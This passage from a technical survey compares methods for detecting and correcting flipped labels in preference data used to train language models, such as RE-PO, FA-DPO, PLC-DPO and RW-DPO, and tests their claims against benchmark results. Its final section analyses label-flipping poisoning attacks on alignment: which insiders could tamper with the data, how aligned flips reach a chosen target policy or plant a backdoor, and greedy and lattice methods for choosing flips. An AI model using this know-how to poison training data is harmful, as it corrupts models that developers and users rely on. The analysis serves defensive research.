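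Flip rates are even harder to infer when every example has its own. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe each example's flip probabilities with a transition matrix. They say these matrices are unidentifiable, so they add the assumption that similar examples have similar matrices.

### Counting errors with confident learning

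In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones they are. Their method works with any classifier, provided it was not trained on the examples being checked. They therefore split the data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.

One can adapt the method to comparisons by putting the two answers in each pair in random order and treating "first is better" and "second is better" as the classes. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, 500 with each label.

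1. Among pairs labeled "first", average the predicted probability that the first answer is better. Suppose this is 0.70. That becomes the threshold for "first", and suppose the same calculation gives 0.70 for "second".
2. Count the pairs that pass a threshold. Of the 500 labeled "first", suppose 320 have at least a 0.70 probability for "first" and 80 have at least 0.70 for "second". The other 100 pass neither threshold and don't count.
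3. Scale the counts back up to 500. The 80 contradictions are a fifth of the 400 counted pairs, so the method estimates 100 errors among the 500.

If the other class gives the same counts, the estimated flip rate is 20%, and the method identifies 160 specific labels as suspect. Each class's threshold depends on how confident the model usually is about that class, so overconfidence in one class distorts the count less than it would with a fixed cutoff.

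Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the error rate depends only on the true class and each predicted probability falls on the correct side of its threshold. They start from an ideal case in which all examples of a class have the same chance of a wrong label and the same predictions, so no example is borderline.

Close calls are common in preference data, and confident learning counts them as errors. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, every pair has a reward gap of |d| = 2, and the model predicts the probabilities perfectly. Labelers still choose the lower-reward answer 12% of the time. The model gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.79, so the method reports that 12% of the labels are wrong.

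In their main test, Northcutt and colleagues put errors into 20%, 40% or 70% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training on data cleaned by their method gave better classifiers than seven competing methods, which is indirect evidence that it found many of the errors. The method suits photographs of dogs and trucks better than preferences, because careful people agree on what the photographs show. But even with photographs, some of the apparent errors it found in ImageNet, a larger collection, depend on how the classes are defined. It estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were mislabeled as "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

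### Annotators with different error rates

Some datasets record who labeled each pair. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that uses this information to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rate together. It can start with the majority vote as its guess for each label. It then alternates between estimating how often each annotator disagrees with the current guesses and revising those guesses, giving more weight to the reliable annotators.

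Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or four to one, so the method's estimate is A despite the majority vote. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all favor long answers, they will make the same mistakes and appear reliable because they agree.

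Crowd-BT, published in 2013, combines this idea with Bradley-Terry. It estimates a score for every item and a reliability for every annotator, and it allows for a reliable annotator sometimes choosing the lower-scored item. Comparing annotators on similar pairs shows which of them are more reliable, but by itself it doesn't determine their flip rates. If one annotator chooses A in 80% of a group of similar pairs and another chooses A in 65%, their flip rates could be 0% and 25%, or 10% and 30%.

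Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build on both methods to train language models. For each pair, RE-PO computes the probability c that the recorded label is correct:

c = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Here z is the policy's current margin and ε is the annotator's estimated flip rate. RE-PO then trains on both the recorded label and its reverse, weighting them by c and 1 − c. It also moves the annotator's estimated reliability, 1 − ε, a tenth of the way toward the average c of that annotator's pairs in the batch. By default, the estimated flip rate starts at 10%.

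When training begins, every margin is zero and every pair's c, the probability that its label is correct, equals 1 − ε. The estimate of ε therefore doesn't change until the policy has learned to favor some answers. With ε at 10%, a pair with margin 2 has a c of 0.99, one with margin −2 has 0.55, and one with margin −4 has 0.14.

When ε is below one half, RE-PO's push toward the recorded winner, c − σ(z), is always positive, so RE-PO discounts suspicious labels but never reverses them. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a low c turns training toward the reverse of the label. RE-PO has the same gradient as the exact likelihood loss, but it estimates ε during training.

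### How well RE-PO recovers the flip rate

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, as long as the policy already matches the true preference probabilities. This assumption supplies d, the quantity that labels alone can't separate from ε. If the policy's margins are too large or too small, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose the policy contradicts 20% of labels and all its margins have the same size. Holding the margins fixed and repeating the update until it settles gives these estimates:

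| Size of the margins | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 19% |

A policy with small margins attributes all the contradictions to chance, while a confident one attributes nearly all of them to flips.

Cao and colleagues tested the estimate on copies of UltraFeedback. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added different amounts of noise, and trained a model with half a billion parameters. The estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability, both with one simulated annotator and with two when only the second became noisier. As far as the description shows, the added noise was unrelated to the content of the pairs, so the test doesn't cover biases that annotators share.

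RE-PO estimated that most of MultiPref's 227 annotators were highly reliable and a minority were much less so. Raising the starting value for reliability from 80% to 99% moved the main group of estimates closer to 100%, but the low-rated minority remained. The ranking of annotators is therefore probably more trustworthy than the absolute flip rates.

When RE-PO flags an individual pair as probably mislabeled, the case can be convincing. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers gave the right number and added an explanation, but the answer labeled as preferred then invented many more problems and solved them, some incorrectly. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this label was correct.

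Mistral-7B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with RE-PO, compared with 28.5% with DPO. The gain depends on the settings. With starting reliabilities of 55%, 75% or 99% instead of 90%, the win rate was about 31%. With MultiPref data, RE-PO improved on DPO by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* calls its method FA-DPO ("Flipping-Aware DPO"). Its logistic regression uses the answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, the features are the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. After a warm-up phase, FA-DPO alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

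FA-DPO's features are the same whichever answer comes first, so it can't model some important biases. In the earlier example, labelers who favor length make mistakes only when the shorter answer is better. But the absolute difference in length is the same whether the shorter or the longer answer is better, so FA-DPO can't give these two cases different flip rates.

Each of the method's two proofs covers one half of the method and assumes the other half is already right, so the theory doesn't explain how training succeeds when both start out wrong. In practice, with 20% of labels flipped on HH Golden, an easier version of Anthropic's data, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

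On injected flips, the predicted and actual flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935, but the test suited the method. A logistic model of the same general kind as the method's own generated the flips, and every pair with a flip probability above 0.8 had its label reversed. The learned flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two answers. In effect, the labels were reliable for short pairs and reversed for long ones, a pattern a model can learn if the policy applies what it learned from the short pairs to the long ones.

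This also explains why accuracy barely depended on the number of flips. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Pythia-1B reached 70.8% accuracy with FA-DPO and 51.9% with DPO. Such flips destroy little information once the model has learned the rule behind them. However, the same data could arise if people really wanted something different from long answers, and FA-DPO would then reverse correct labels. Without injected flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was the same as DPO's.

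### Learning the weights

Meta-reweighting trains a small network to assign each pair a weight, without assuming a particular form of noise. The usual version requires a trusted set of comparisons. It temporarily updates the policy using the current weights, measures the loss on the trusted set, and adjusts the weighting network so that the next update would reduce that loss.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, replace the trusted set with a consistency test that doesn't use the recorded labels. They reword each prompt by translating it from English into Chinese and back. If the temporarily updated policy gives one answer at least a 60% chance of being better under the original prompt, the method treats that answer as correct and rewards the policy for preferring it under the reworded prompt too.

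The output is a set of weights rather than a flip rate. Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random in two datasets, trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch, and reported the average weights. The last column is calculated from those averages.

| Data | Flips | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Flips' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
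| Reddit summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

When 20% of the summary labels are flipped, the weighting halves the influence that the flipped labels would otherwise have. When 40% of the dialogue labels are flipped, it barely distinguishes the flipped labels from the correct ones. This may be partly because the dialogue data already contained errors, so some of the flips corrected wrong labels.

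Qu and colleagues also prove that ideal weights can recover the policy that clean labels would produce. The proof uses the true preference probabilities to judge the weights, so it supports the version with a trusted set but not the consistency test. The two versions performed similarly in their experiments. With 30% of the dialogue comparisons flipped, GPT-5.1 preferred the consistency version's answers to DPO's in 74.0% of cases, compared with 73.4% for the trusted-set version. A fixed weight of σ(z) reached 63.9% on the same test and slightly beat the learned weights on summaries at the same flip rate, so part of the benefit comes from discounting contradictions.

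### Judging labels with a model trained on them

Most of these estimators check the labels against a model trained on those same labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the model has memorized half of the flips, its predictions differ from only the other half, and the estimated rate falls to about 10%. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* found that scoring the training comparisons understates the flip rate, so it fits the rewards on four fifths of the data and estimates the rate on the rest. Training for a single epoch helps in a similar way, because each pair can be scored before the policy trains on it.

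Held-out predictions don't help with a bias that runs through the whole dataset. In the earlier example of labelers who favor length, a model that learns their bias will contradict 3% of the labels, all of them correct, and accept the 7% that are wrong. The consistency test also fails, because the model will favor the longer answer however the prompt is worded.

Luo and colleagues describe an extreme form of the problem, in which each pair has its own reliability. Trusting every label then explains the data exactly as well as trusting the reverse of every label and reversing the policy's preferences. Their method is biased toward the first explanation because it starts from a policy trained on the recorded labels and penalizes distrusting them. But when flips depend on a feature of the pairs, that initial policy can learn the wrong preferences, and later rounds of correction stay close to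 it. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that RE-PO might trust incorrect labels if the starting model were badly misaligned.

A small set of trusted labels can reveal such a bias if it covers the affected pairs. In the length example, a random sample of 400 comparisons would include about 40 in which the shorter answer is better. Careful relabeling would show that about 28 of those 40 had the wrong label, enough to conclude that the labelers, and any model that agrees with them, are unreliable on such pairs.

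## Does removing or reversing suspected errors produce better models?

No method can find every flip from one label per pair, so any method that acts on its suspicions also changes some correct labels. The harm depends on the action. Suppose a share p of the flagged labels are wrong. Early in training, when each wrong label cancels one correct label, the flagged group contributes a net signal per pair of

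- 1 − 2p if the developer keeps the labels,
- 0 if the developer removes the pairs,
- 2p − 1 if the developer reverses the labels.

Reversing the flagged labels is best when more than half of them are wrong, and keeping them is best when fewer than half are. Removing the flagged pairs is a reasonable hedge when the fraction of wrong labels is unknown, but by this count it never beats both alternatives. If removal does beat both in an experiment, either the flagged pairs have some fault besides a reversed label, or the cleaning changed something else.

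### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned each dataset, trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred answers that remained, and then ran one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1. GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained the same way on the original data, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

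The methods flag pairs in five main ways:

- **Single judge.** GPT-4o scores both answers, and the method flags the pair if the labeled loser scores higher.
- **Reward-gap filtering.** This method uses Wang and colleagues' average reward difference, from eight models trained on the dataset itself, and flags the lowest 10% to 40% of pairs.
- **Reward-model voting.** Six public reward models score each pair. One version flags the pair if at least four of them prefer the labeled loser, and a stricter version requires all six.
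- **Difficulty.** A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict an answer. One version uses only the preferred answer, and another compares the two answers.
- **Prompt tags.** A model tags each prompt by topic and intent. The method keeps 6,000 prompts, chosen for having many tags or for covering a wide variety of them, and ignores the labels.

These are the results on HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to harmful prompts:

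| Flagging method | Action | HH-RLHF: wins or ties | HH-RLHF: reward | PKU: wins or ties | PKU: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | – | 6.0 | – | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 49.0% | 6.1 | 73.0% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 57.0% | 5.8 | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 68.0% | 6.3 | 66.5% | 6.5 |
| Reward gap | Reverse | 52.0% | 5.2 | 64.5% | 6.1 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 61.5% | 6.3 | 52.5% | 3.3 |
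| All six reward models | Reverse | 62.5% | 6.8 | 55.5% | 3.2 |
| Majority of reward models | Remove | 70.5% | 7.3 | 77.0% | 8.5 |
| Majority of reward models | Reverse | 69.5% | 7.0 | 55.0% | 3.2 |
| Difficulty of winner | Remove | 38.5% | 4.0 | 67.5% | 6.2 |
| Difficulty gap | Remove | 73.0% | 5.8 | 77.0% | 7.1 |
| Difficulty gap | Reverse | 56.5% | 5.3 | 66.0% | 5.2 |
| Many tags | Remove | 76.0% | 6.7 | 78.0% | 7.0 |
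| Varied tags | Remove | 69.5% | 6.8 | 71.0% | 7.2 |

Removing the pairs flagged by a majority of reward models gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Five flagging methods have both a removal and a reversal version, which makes 20 matched comparisons across the datasets. Removal earned the higher reward in 16 of them. Two of the four exceptions came from the unanimous vote, where reversal should do best because the flags are most reliable.

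A committee of reward models can identify wrong labels more reliably than a single model. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong and each model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Only half of the labels that a single model flags are wrong. If six such models make independent mistakes, 88% of the labels flagged by a majority are wrong. Real reward models share training data and biases, so the improvement is smaller in practice.

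Yeh and Li explain the result differently. They write that a single judge forced to choose between two equally bad answers keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits and so tends to remove it. But their rule keeps a pair when the vote is three to three. If all six models choose at random between equally bad answers, the majority rule removes 34% of the pairs, while a single judge would remove about half.

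The gains from majority removal extended to other losses. With Llama-3-8B, majority removal raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and loss, including all four with rDPO. Across five base models trained with DPO, it raised the reward every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The benefit of cleaning therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on the loss.

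### What cleaning changes besides the labels

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward was 6.3 when the pairs flagged by the majority were kept, 8.5 when they were removed and 3.2 when their labels were reversed. According to the net-signal count, removal could not beat both alternatives if pairs differed only in whether their labels were correct.

One likely reason is that some pairs are bad under either label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to these prompts were usually generic or invented, so reversing the label can't fix the pair.

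Cleaning also changes the imitation stage before DPO. After a reversal, the model learns to imitate the answer that people originally rejected, whereas removal leaves it with fewer answers to imitate. Part of the difference between reversal and removal may therefore arise before preference optimization begins.

Filtering also shortens training. The tag-based methods keep 6,000 of 160,800 HH-RLHF prompts, less than 4%. At 64 pairs per update, that is about 94 updates instead of 2,500, so the model has much less time to memorize wrong labels. Keeping the prompts with many tags gave the highest rate of wins or ties on both datasets in the table, even though the tag-based methods cannot detect flipped labels. Shorter training could explain this result, but so could better prompts.

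Another weakness is that the evaluation counts ties as wins, so two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, a score near 70% also has a standard error of about three points.

One result on PKU-SafeRLHF suggests that training runs vary a lot. Removing the pairs that all six reward models flagged cut the reward to 3.3, but removing those pairs plus the others that a majority flagged raised it to 8.5. The pattern was the same under two alternative reward models, so the choice of scoring model does not explain it. Yeh and Li report one figure per setting with no spread across runs, so small differences in the table are not reliable.

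### Reversal before training and shifts during it

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PerpCorrect, a method that reverses suspected flips before the main training run. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. PerpCorrect scores each pair by the log-perplexity of the labeled winner minus that of the labeled loser. A flip reverses the sign of this score, so the scores of correct and flipped pairs should form two mirror-image bell curves.

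With an ordinary model, the score curves for correct and flipped pairs overlap too much to be useful. PerpCorrect therefore trains a helper model on about 50 trusted pairs, adds the training pairs with the most extreme scores to the trusted set (reversing those that look flipped), and repeats. Finally, it reverses every pair on the flipped side of the point where the two curves cross. Kong and colleagues report higher reward accuracy than with DPO, cDPO or rDPO on HH Golden with 10% to 40% random flips. HH Golden is an easy test because the preferred answers are clearly better. In data with many near-ties, the curves would overlap even with a good helper model.

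Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep the labels but let each pair have an excuse. Their method, R3M, replaces the margin z with z + δ, where δ is a separate shift for each pair, and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. At each step, the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

Substituting this back into the loss changes the policy's gradient weight to the smaller of σ(−z) and λ. With λ = 0.7, for example, a pair at margin −2 has a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.88. R3M thus caps the weight on contradictions but does not reduce it further as they grow. The loss remains convex and still meets the conditions of Long and Servedio's theorem.

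Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M learns the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their error bound includes that number divided by the size of the dataset, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero if the flip rate is constant. The theorem also sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n pairs. At that setting, the penalty for any shift exceeds the resulting reduction in loss, so the best shift for every pair is zero. R3M then becomes ordinary training, and the bound doesn't show that the shifts help.

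R3M outperformed DPO on dialogue and summaries, with Claude 3 as the judge. Bukharin and colleagues infer from this that the original datasets probably contain some wrong labels. That is plausible, but capping the weights might also help with correct labels that are too hard for the model.

### One update of PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, published in August 2026 by Cho and colleagues, decides during training whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied. After a warm-up with plain DPO for the first 7% of training, one update works as follows:

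1. Compute the pair's margin z and standardize it: u = (z − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
2. Give "clean" a score of u/0.55, "flip" a score of −u/0.55 and "tie" a score of −|u|/1.15. Add a fixed starting value to each, then convert the three scores into shares that sum to one.
3. Mix three losses in those shares. The clean loss is DPO's, the flip loss is DPO's with the label reversed, and the tie loss pulls the margin toward zero.
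4. Blend this mixture with the plain DPO loss. The mixture can make up as much as 85% of the total, and its share is larger when one of the three states clearly dominates.

The constants come from the "aggressive" preset, which Cho and colleagues use for their main results.

PLC-DPO's first step subtracts the mean, so it compares each pair with the average pair rather than with zero. Suppose recent margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0 is then one standard deviation below average. With equal starting values, PLC-DPO assigns 91% to "flip" for this pair, even though the policy has no preference, and pushes the policy toward the answer labeled worse.

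### One update of RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues published RW-DPO in October 2026. It gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust, 0.5 means that the label carries no information and 0 means full reversal. The loss on a pair is

−log[wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z)].

This is the exact likelihood loss with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for every pair. Without a restriction, the method could explain away any label, so it also adds a penalty for lowering w. One update has three steps:

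1. Divide the margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins, without subtracting the mean. A negative value still means that the policy disagrees with the label.
2. If the scaled margin is above −0.85, set w to 1. Otherwise, let m = tanh(scaled margin / 2) and set w = k(1 − m) / [2|m|(1 + k)]. The constant k starts at 1.34 and falls slightly as w falls, so the method repeats this step until w settles.
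3. Update the policy with the loss above, holding w fixed.

When a pair's margin is −2 and the spread is 1, the formula first gives w = 0.66 and then settles at 0.64. The table compares how strongly all three methods push toward the labeled winner, under the same assumptions about recent margins as in the PLC-DPO example. Negative numbers indicate a push toward the labeled loser.

| Recorded margin | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
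|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Both methods nearly ignore the strongly misranked pair. They differ most in the middle row, where RW-DPO leaves the pair alone. PLC-DPO's figure in that row depends on the starting values, which Cho and colleagues don't list. If those values favored "clean" over "flip" by eight to one, the push would be about zero.

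RW-DPO can reverse labels under some settings, but not those Luo and colleagues used for the language model, where w never falls below 0.54. In their simulations, a setting designed for reversal reversed 27% of flipped labels when the flips included moderately clear pairs, and 85% when they were limited to very clear pairs. About 98–99% of its reversals were correct. Tuning on clean validation data still mostly favored lowering weights over reversing labels, because the harm from reversing a few correct labels outweighed the benefit of reversing a flip.

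### The comparison on UltraFeedback

Luo and colleagues tested five methods with the PLC-DPO team's training recipe and evaluation code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons for two epochs, with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare the answers to 2,000 prompts with those from a model trained with DPO on the original labels. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true rate of injected flips.

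| Method | No injected flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO beats DPO by 20.6 points and even beats DPO trained without injected flips. PLC-DPO does as well as RW-DPO, since the gaps between them are within the variation across seeds.

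The flat row in the table appears only after the second epoch. After one epoch, measured against the same two-epoch reference, both methods scored lower with 30% injected flips than with none. RW-DPO fell from 48.8% to 31.6% and DPO from 37.8% to 26.4%, which reduced RW-DPO's lead from 11 points to about 5.

### How much of the gain is repair?

RW-DPO's flags are too inaccurate to explain a 20-point gain. It missed about 70% of the flips, and only 24% of its flags were correct at a 10% flip rate, 40% at 20%, and 50% at 30%. Removing every flagged pair from the 30% dataset would lower the flip rate only to about 26%. DPO's results at 20% and 30% suggest that this would add about three points. The flagged flips have unusually high gradient weights, so the true gain could be larger, but it probably wouldn't reach 20 points.

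PLC-DPO's results are harder to explain by repair. Its corrections targeted flipped pairs no more than chance would predict, yet its win rates matched those of RW-DPO, which applied corrections two to three times as heavy to flipped pairs as to correctly labeled ones. However, Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model. The corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training, before the policy fitted some of the wrong labels.

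Cho and colleagues report mixed results on how well the "flip" share identifies flipped pairs. They measure this with AUROC, the chance that a random flipped pair has a higher "flip" share than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.73 in a test with 20% flips. When the flips fell on "hard" pairs in another test, it was 0.29 at a 5% flip rate, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. Values below 0.5 make sense if hard pairs are those where the policy disagrees with the original label, because a flip then makes the label agree with the policy.

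The clean held-out accuracy in the tests by Luo and colleagues also counts against repair:

| Method | No injected flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | – | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| cDPO | – | 65.6% | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 64.0% | 63.6% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 65.1% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 61.2% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO rank clean pairs less accurately than DPO, and the gap widens as more labels are flipped. If these methods were repairing labels, they should rank clean pairs better than DPO, especially at high flip rates. cDPO has the best accuracy at 30% flips but the worst win rate.

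The gain may instead come partly from regularization, which limits what the model fits and helps whether or not the affected labels are wrong. Both methods largely stop training on pairs that strongly contradict the policy. Gao, Li and colleagues also found that leaving out the hardest pairs improved chat quality, although they thought most of those labels were correct. Applying the correction evenly to all pairs doesn't have the same benefit, since cDPO does this and performs worse than DPO.

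Another possibility is that the policy moves further. Random flips hardly changed DPO's accuracy in this test, as the theory predicts, but they weaken its preferences. Without injected flips, a second epoch raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%, so in this setup more training in roughly the same direction produces answers the judge prefers. Discounting labels that oppose the policy would have a similar effect without making its rankings more accurate.

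The gains without injected flips don't establish either explanation, because UltraFeedback has errors of its own. Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a held-out sample, and PLC-DPO's "flip" share predicted these disagreements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. But the same reward model also judged the win rates. Some of the "errors" may only reflect Skywork's preferences, and training against those labels would raise the win rate anyway. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for a larger model, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but its win rate on one test was 61%, compared with 77% under Skywork.

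### PLC-DPO's own noise tests

Cho and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model for one epoch on data with different flip rates. They report win rates against DPO trained without injected flips on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
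| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

(γ-PO is a variant of DPO that sets a different target margin for each pair.)

At 30% flips, PLC-DPO leads ROPO by five points, or four prompts. Each figure comes from one training run, and in a separate test without injected flips, PLC-DPO's Vicuna score had a standard deviation of seven points across three seeds. These results therefore don't show which of the two is better, though both score well above the other methods at 20% and 30% flips.

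Vicuna is also a favorable choice of test prompts. Without injected flips, the same model scored 66.9% on Vicuna but only 42.5% on MT-Bench, another set of 80 prompts, and 45.8% on HH-RLHF.

Cho and colleagues' "rDPO" row is poor evidence against noise-corrected rDPO. They cite Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper about length bias, for this baseline, and cite Chowdhury and colleagues separately when they discuss robust losses. Their baseline settings don't mention an assumed flip rate, which the noise-corrected loss needs. The row may therefore show a length-regularized version of DPO, or the citation may be a mistake. Luo and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they name Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

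Tests on other datasets give stronger support for PLC-DPO's robustness. Without injected flips, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO only matched one trained with DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which have comparatively clean labels. When both methods trained on data with 30% flips, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix. ROPO reached 69.3% and 68.7% without reversing any labels, so discounting contradictions can provide much of this advantage.

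On HH Golden, however, fixing labels can't account for much of PLC-DPO's gain. The dataset's preferred answers are high-quality replacements, so few of its labels should be wrong. Yet PLC-DPO beat DPO there by an average of 24 points without any injected flips, its largest gain on any of the four datasets in the main comparison. A direct test would inject known flips into such a dataset and apply the correction to every pair except the flipped ones. Any gain that remained would have to come from something other than fixing labels.

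## How much can an adversary achieve by flipping labels?

Random flips weaken the preferences that correct labels teach, but their other effects mostly cancel out. An attacker can choose flips that all push the policy the same way. If each flip pushes equally hard, 8,000 flips aligned in a direction unrelated to the true preferences add up to 8,000 times one push, while 8,000 random flips add up to only about 90 times one push (the square root of 8,000) in that direction.

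### Who could change the data

Several kinds of people can influence preference data, with different powers:

| Attacker | Can choose | Can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Labels on assigned pairs | Prompts, answers, other people's labels |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Prompts, answers and labels of new pairs | Existing pairs |
| Person with access to the stored data | Any label, and perhaps the prompts | – |
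| User who rates a chatbot's answers | Prompts and ratings | The answers, which the chatbot writes |

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator arguably the most realistic attacker (*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*). But one annotator supplies only a small share of the labels. In MultiPref, which had 227 annotators, the average share was about 0.4%. Most published attacks search the whole dataset for the most damaging flips, which requires access to the stored data or a large group of colluding annotators.

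The attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Theoretical work usually assumes the attacker knows the model's features and every pair in the dataset, while a chatbot user may know nothing about either.

An attacker may want to cause general damage, such as less safe answers on every topic, or to move the model toward a specific target policy. The attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose.

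### Flips that add up to a target

Yang and colleagues analyze an attacker who wants log-linear DPO to produce a particular policy. They add a term to the DPO loss, scaled by a constant λ, that penalizes moving the parameters away from the reference. The loss then has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero.

Let θ† be the target parameters and g† the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. This gradient measures how hard the correct labels would pull the policy away from the target. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector vᵢ = βΔψᵢ, as explained earlier, so training ends exactly at the target when

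g† + Σ vᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over the flipped pairs. If a small gradient is left over, training still ends near the target.

Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. A feature difference is then at most 2 long and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 copies of one comparison, all correctly labeled, with the longest possible feature difference. Ignoring the penalty, the formula gives 100 flips for a target margin of 2.2, 500 for a margin of 0 and 900 for −2.2. These are the flip rates at which the balance margin takes those values, so in this case the bound is exact.

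The pairs in a real dataset cover many different questions, and an attacker has to outweigh only those that affect the target. If ten pairs teach the model how long to boil an egg, and no other pairs share their features, flipping six of them reverses what the model learns, regardless of the dataset's size.

### Why computational hardness offers little protection

Yang and colleagues state that deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem resembles picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total, but with vectors instead of numbers.

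But an attacker doesn't need to solve every case or find the smallest set of flips. Yang and colleagues propose one method based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and a much faster greedy method that picks one flip at a time. On a problem with 50 pairs and seven planted flips, both methods found all seven. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took about 0.14 milliseconds.

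Kusaka and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by allowing fractional labels, such as 70% for one answer. This turns the search into a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Rounding the solution back to whole labels makes the attack less exact, but in simulations with enough data the error was only around 10% of the attack's effect, even with one label per pair.

### Proving that K flips are too few

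The same geometry can sometimes rule out an attack. Let B be the length of the largest shift that one flip can cause. Let μ, the coherence, be the largest overlap in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Then K flips can shift the gradient by at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1)).

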